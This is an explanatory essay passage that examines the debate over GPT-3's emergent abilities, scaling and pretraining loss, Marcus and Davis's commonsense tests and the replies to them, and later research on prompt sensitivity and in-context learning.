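"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" showed that a model's score can jump without a sudden change in the model itself. But all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since an accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit. A developer who sees only the small models still has to guess when larger ones will be accurate enough to be useful, and drawing a smooth curve afterwards doesn't solve that problem.

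The dispute has since moved beyond how tasks are scored. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs split into those that learned the skill and those that didn't, and the share that learned it changed gradually with model size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a smooth climb by chance. Some jumps are real differences between individual models, but they don't show that a skill appears at a fixed size. Nobody could have checked this for GPT-3 in 2020 because there was only one full-sized model.

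### In what sense the abilities came "for free"

People often said that GPT-3 acquired its abilities for free. This could mean that it needed no task-specific data, needed no new methods, or cost little.

The claim about data was nearly true of GPT-3, since a user had to supply only the examples in the prompt. Its training text did contain translations, sums and quizzes, but nobody had to collect them to teach those tasks. Later systems depended more on deliberate training on particular tasks. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures from around the time developers began training models to reason. The exception was a test in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, some of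 the new ability comes from training on particular kinds of work.

"No new methods" describes the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 well, and the years after it badly. Developers added four things:

- **Human feedback:** they fine-tuned models on people's judgements of which answers were better, which made them follow instructions more reliably.
- **Reinforcement learning for reasoning:** they rewarded models for correct solutions to problems whose answers a program could check.
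- **Computation at answering time:** they let a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answered.
- **Tools:** they connected models to software that could search, calculate or run code.

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss. But GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. An argument that infers ability from loss can't explain this gain, because the loss barely changed.

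A defender of scale can answer that these methods are also simple, improve with more computation, and work only on a model that pretraining has already made capable. Raschka (2026) similarly writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model use it. This defence fits Branwen's view, which included reinforcement learning. But it doesn't support the claim that predicting text on a larger scale was enough, and Brown and colleagues themselves expected that method to reach limits.

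Branwen estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million in 2020 dollars, at list prices for computing, and said that the whole research project had cost much more. Once the model existed, an extra task cost almost nothing, because generating a hundred pages of text took about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth a few cents. This is the best argument for calling extra tasks "free". But in a footnote whose assumptions he called irresponsible, Branwen guessed that human-level prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation, which would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020.

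### Branwen's forecasts

Branwen correctly predicted the direction of research but misjudged how other organisations would respond. In the summary of his essay, written after outsiders had gained access to GPT-3, he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He believed that Google and DeepMind had the money and computers but lacked conviction. For a few months this looked correct. On 26 October 2020 he noted that no other comparable model had passed 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size.

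By May 2022, when Branwen wrote *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, and both DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority. He predicted then that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and its rivals rushed to follow. In a later note, Branwen called that prediction the most important one he had got wrong.

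Other forecasts from 2022 turned out better, including rapid progress in generated video and music and a possible breakthrough in mathematics. Some remain open. For example, he expected that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by small, deliberate changes to an image, but by 2025 he conceded that nobody had shown this. He made most of these assessments himself, and he is more likely than a critic to be generous. Even so, the record supports his confidence in scaling more than his judgments about companies.

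He also assessed the system he had imagined in 2020, a multimodal agent built around a language model. On 19 October 2025 he added, "Roughly, yes." That fairly describes where the field went, and it also shows how much the field had to add to the language model.

### Is loss now falling faster than scale predicts?

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He argued that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training better predictors on a very large body of data. His argument is close to Branwen's second step, but he had six more years of results to support it.

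Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that the chart shows little change in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He inferred that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, which was just a larger model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the one for an internal model. It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

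Under a standard scaling law, the loss should fall more slowly over time. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by a constant percentage, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. For scale alone to make the loss fall seven times faster, the logarithm of computation would have to grow at least seven times faster. A company that had been quadrupling its computation each year would have to multiply it by about 16,000 each year instead. The loss is therefore falling faster than steady growth in scale would explain.

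But growth was probably not steady. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used the larger computers that had since become available. This would explain both the flat stretch and the sudden fall. The explanation is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the published chart, which plots loss against dates and leaves out the computation each model used. Raschka asked for an axis showing computation. Without one, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better methods or data. The test text is also a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement.

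Loss and ability have not moved together either. In November 2026 nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Its pretraining loss was flat at the time. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, likewise wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

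In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve in ways that pretraining loss doesn't measure. Among models whose parameters anyone can download, he found that capability scores at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. He was unsure whether the figure would hold for the leading companies' private models. If it does, about half of recent progress would have continued even if pretraining loss had stopped falling.

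## Marcus and Davis's case that GPT-3 did not understand, and the replies

A falling loss shows that a model is getting better at predicting text, but not whether it understands the text. In August 2020 the sceptics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis of New York University tested GPT-3 on everyday situations. Marcus was a professor emeritus who ran the company Robust.AI, and Davis was a computer scientist. In their MIT Technology Review article, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), they asked whether the model was an important step toward AGI and answered, "We doubt it."

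### The tests

OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3 despite repeated requests, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran their prompts for them. Most of the prompts were brief stories that broke off mid-sentence for GPT-3 to continue.

In one story, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay, but you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story by having you drink it, and then added, "You are now dead."

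In another example, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half. Marcus and Davis pointed out that people tip a table on its side or take off its legs. Removing the top half of the door would not make the doorway wider, and a table saw is built into a bench, so it can't be used on a door that is still standing.

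In the third story, a defence lawyer finds on the morning of a court appearance that his suit trousers are stained, but his bathing suit is clean, stylish and expensive. GPT-3 had him wear the bathing suit to court, where a bailiff showed him in.

Marcus and Davis thought these mistakes had a common cause. They believed GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" because phrases like that often follow phrases like the ones in the prompt, whereas an intelligent reader would have asked whether the mixture was safe.

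Marcus and Davis published all their results separately in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which lists 157 runs of about 80 stories. Summers-Stay ran nearly all the stories twice, once at "temperature zero", where GPT-3 always picks the most probable next token, and once at his own preferred settings, which allowed some randomness. Marcus and Davis graded 71 of the continuations as successes (45%), 70 as failures (45%) and 16 as flawed (10%).

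Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts to be hard for language software. They tried them on AI Dungeon, which ran on a version of GPT-3, and threw out the ones that got reasonable answers, without recording how many. The 45% therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-3 failed at common sense, and Marcus and Davis themselves called the totals "essentially meaningless". Like the selected demos, a sample chosen this way shows only what kinds of answers GPT-3 could give.

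The article also printed only failed runs. With Summers-Stay's settings, GPT-3 had answered the table problem sensibly, writing that you would have to take the table apart. It failed the grape juice and bathing suit problems with both sets of settings.

The most damaging evidence against GPT-3's understanding is in the full list of tests but not in the article. Marcus and Davis also ran the juice story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of grape juice. At temperature zero, the drinker ended up in hospital in all three versions but died after drinking the grape juice. At the other settings, the drinker gulps down the bleach and it "tastes OK", while the grape juice alarms the drinker's brother. GPT-3 never treated bleach as more dangerous than grape juice. Marcus and Davis marked the three hospital endings as successes, but GPT-3 may have based them mostly on the pattern of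 the story rather than on what was in the glass.

### Which claims the examples support

The article contains three claims of very different strength: that GPT-3 was unreliable, that it had learned about words but nothing about the world, and that more data would not fix this.

The examples are enough to show that GPT-3 is unreliable. If a system sometimes writes that grape juice is deadly, its users have to check what it writes, no matter how the examples were found.

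Marcus and Davis's claim that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more" is much harder to establish, and some of their own results fit poorly with it. In one long prompt, a hotel keeper gives directions to a bridge and warns that if you reach Gloucester, the town with a huge stone Masonic lodge, you have gone too far. You walk along thinking about your daughter, then look up and see a granite building with the sign "Order of the Masons". GPT-3 wrote at both settings that you were in Gloucester, and at temperature zero it added that you had gone too far. Matching "Masons" to "Masonic" could explain part of this success, so it doesn't prove that GPT-3 had anything like a map of the route. Nor does a failure with grape juice prove that it had no knowledge of drinks, because continuations alone are poor evidence of what happens inside a model.

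Tests of a single model can't show what a larger one trained on more data would do. Marcus and Davis said that GPT-2 had "exactly the same weaknesses", and they reused a question about clothes left at the dry cleaner's that GPT-2 had also failed. But they gave no scores for the two models on the same set of questions, so their judgement that the larger model had helped "only a bit" was an impression. They also mistakenly wrote that the data had grown a hundredfold; the number of parameters had grown by about that much.

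### Was the prompt at fault?

Defenders of GPT-3 replied that a bad answer may result from the prompt. Marcus and Davis had expected this reply and supplied an example that supported it. They put the grape juice story in a longer prompt, where they explained that some actions have serious consequences and others are perfectly fine, and gave GPT-3 two answers to choose from. It correctly chose "This is a safe mixture."

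Branwen, who had made the scaling argument, generalized the reply. He argued that a good answer shows that the model has an ability, but a bad one shows only that this prompt, at these settings, failed to bring it out, so the test should be whether any prompt works. He also thought that prompts shouldn't contain pointless details, because details in human writing usually matter. This is a fair complaint about the grape juice prompt. When a story mentions that you couldn't smell your drink, readers expect something bad to happen, and GPT-3 was trained to continue text, not to give safety advice.

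But accepting "any prompt" makes the test too generous. A model that guessed at random between two answers would be right at least once in five tries 97% of the time, so trying five wordings will probably turn up one that "works". Marcus and Davis did not report running the longer prompt with bleach, so a model that called every mixture safe would have passed. A fairer test would fix the wording first and then try it on new questions, some with one right answer and some with the other.

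Kevin Lacker's nonsense questions led to a test of roughly this kind. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker (2020) had used OpenAI's suggested question-and-answer prompt, which contained five sensible questions with their answers. GPT-3 answered his nonsense questions by stating that the sun has one eye and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. When he asked whether it understood the questions, it answered that it did. Lacker cautioned that the prompt contained no examples of nonsense and that a different prompt could change the results drastically.

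Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then wrote a different prompt, which described a brilliant AI that answers normal questions but replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and included two examples of nonsense. Arram Sabeti, in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, added more examples and tried the prompt on new questions. GPT-3 rejected 14 of the 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of the 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven it wrongly rejected were questions nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra ate for breakfast on the day she met Caesar.

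So Lacker's original results did not show that GPT-3 was unable to tell sense from nonsense. It is less clear what GPT-3 had learned from the new prompt. When it rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", Sabeti noticed that both questions in the prompt beginning with "How" were nonsense. After he added two sensible "How" questions, GPT-3 answered correctly. He also tested eight sensible questions that closely resembled the nonsense in the prompt, but left them out of his totals. For example, the prompt had asked where rocks learn to play piano, so he asked where people learn to play piano. GPT-3 rejected six of the eight.

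Davis (2022) suspected that a prompt of this kind gets GPT-3 to separate ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sensible questions from nonsensical ones. Sabeti's results only partly fit this, because GPT-3 accepted some very odd questions, including whether a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox, and rejected ordinary ones about pianos and rainbows. The questions' resemblance to the examples in the prompt explains these errors better than their oddness does.

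Marcus and Davis answered these replies by saying that nobody knows in advance which wording will give the right answer. This objection is decisive for a user, because someone who has to know that grape juice is safe before they can tell which prompt works has learned nothing from the model. But the objection is about reliability, and it leaves open how much GPT-3 knew.

### What the examples in a prompt do

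Later experiments measured how much the wording matters. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 models four film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", in every possible order, and asked for the label of a fifth. Changing only the order could move the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%.

These figures come from a smaller version of GPT-3, though people often quote them as if they described the full model. The full model was far steadier on this task, averaging 93.6% with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across different sets of examples. But on a test of whether one statement follows from another, it averaged 45.2% with a standard deviation of 19.4 points, so greater size had not eliminated the instability.

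Zhao and colleagues traced much of the instability to simple biases. The models favoured answers that were common in the prompt, that came near its end, or that were common in the pretraining text. To measure the bias, the researchers replaced the review with "N/A", which should come out as half positive and half negative. With one prompt it came out as 61.8% positive. They corrected for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability for "N/A". Suppose a real review then gets 55% for positive and 45% for negative:

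- **Positive:** 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89
- **Negative:** 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18

The correction changes the answer to negative. With four examples in the prompt, it also raised the full GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation from 10.9 points to 1.3. The correction taught the model nothing, so Branwen was right that a low score can hide an ability. But an ordinary user would have got the 61% and, as Marcus and Davis rightly argued, could not have known the model was capable of more.

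In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues examined whether a model learns a task from its prompt or recognises one it already knows, a question the GPT-3 paper had left open. They put 16 worked examples in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a glowing review might be labelled "negative". If the model were learning the task from the examples, this should have ruined its accuracy. Across 26 datasets and 12 combinations of model and scoring method, accuracy usually fell by no more than five points. They ran the full GPT-3 on only six of the datasets, but found the same pattern.

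The examples helped by showing the models the kind of text to expect, the possible answers and the layout. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had mostly learned these tasks in pretraining, and that examples in a prompt might not work for a task the model didn't already grasp to some degree. If so, GPT-3's few-shot scores are stronger evidence that it had practised a very wide range of skills than that it could pick up new ones.

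The result is limited to classification and multiple-choice tasks, most of them familiar kinds such as judging sentiment. On one dataset of financial phrases, random labels lowered a smaller model's score by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also noted that models may rely more on correct examples in artificial tasks. One such task is removing random punctuation from words, at which GPT-3 improved greatly when the prompt included more examples.

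More recent work has made the choice between learning and recognising look too simple. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that, for one transformer block, reading a prompt is mathematically equivalent to having no prompt but slightly different parameters, as if the block had received a little training. This weakens the argument that the process isn't learning because nothing is stored, but it doesn't show how well the learning carries over to new cases.

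De Wynter tested that in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025). According to DAIR.AI's summary, he gave four models nine families of artificial tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt, and collected 1.89 million predictions per model. He argued that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, and accuracy did rise as he added examples. With enough examples, the wording of the prompt and even the choice of model made little difference, which weakens the complaint that everything depends on finding the right phrase. But the models did worse when the test questions differed from the examples, and their scores varied widely between formally similar tasks. He concluded that the models were picking up regularities in the prompt and that this was not a robust way to learn.

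In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu et al. (2025) similarly concluded that in-context learning is more than memorising the training text but less than running an independent symbolic procedure. The claim that GPT-3 had learned "nothing more" than correlations between words was therefore too strong, or at least too vague to test. The suspicion that it generalised shallowly has held up better.

### The same questions in 2022

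Two years after the article, the blogger Scott Alexander retried six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed on the version then available to the public. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) lists four of the new answers as correct, one as questionable and one as wrong. Davis and Marcus objected that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration. They were right, and there was some deterioration. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020, but the later version answered five.

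Davis and Marcus therefore reran the whole set, 80 examples, and graded 50% of the answers as successes. Compared with 45% in 2020, they called this "only a slight improvement". But the 45% combined two settings, and the 2022 run used a temperature of 0.7, the same as in Summers-Stay's preferred settings. Separating the 2020 grades by setting gives a different picture:

| Run | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
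|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, temperature 0 | 82 | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 75 | 31% | 55% | 15% |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

*Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.*

At the same temperature, the success rate rose from 31% to 50%. The comparison is rough because other settings differed and the graders knew which version they were marking. The 2022 answers also tended to be longer, and one bad sentence was enough for a failure. For example, GPT-3 handled a story about a woman adopting a dog from a family whose daughter is allergic to it well until it described the dog and the girl as best friends.

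The three examples from the article had all improved. GPT-3's answer was now to turn the table sideways. It wrote that the juice wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine, which Davis and Marcus marked as flawed. The lawyer still chose the bathing suit. GPT-3 added that this would not normally be appropriate, but spoiled the answer by suggesting that a court might allow it in hot weather. Davis and Marcus agreed that bizarre answers had become much rarer and errors subtler.

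Davis kept looking for failures that summer. He describes the results in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He left out about ten runs in which GPT-3 correctly handled a story about two children, Chloe and Alexander, that it had failed at both settings in 2020. The 2020 failures were therefore not permanent, but it is unclear from these results whether size or data produced the improvement, because OpenAI had also changed the model in other ways.

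Language models' later advances in mathematics are hard to reconcile with the idea that systems trained on text can only stitch together phrases they have seen. The advances are weaker evidence that people can trust what the models write, because a mathematician can run proofs through a checking program and discard the ones that fail. A model that is often wrong can therefore still prove a great deal. Someone who asks a model whether a drink is safe usually gets one answer and has no such program to check it.
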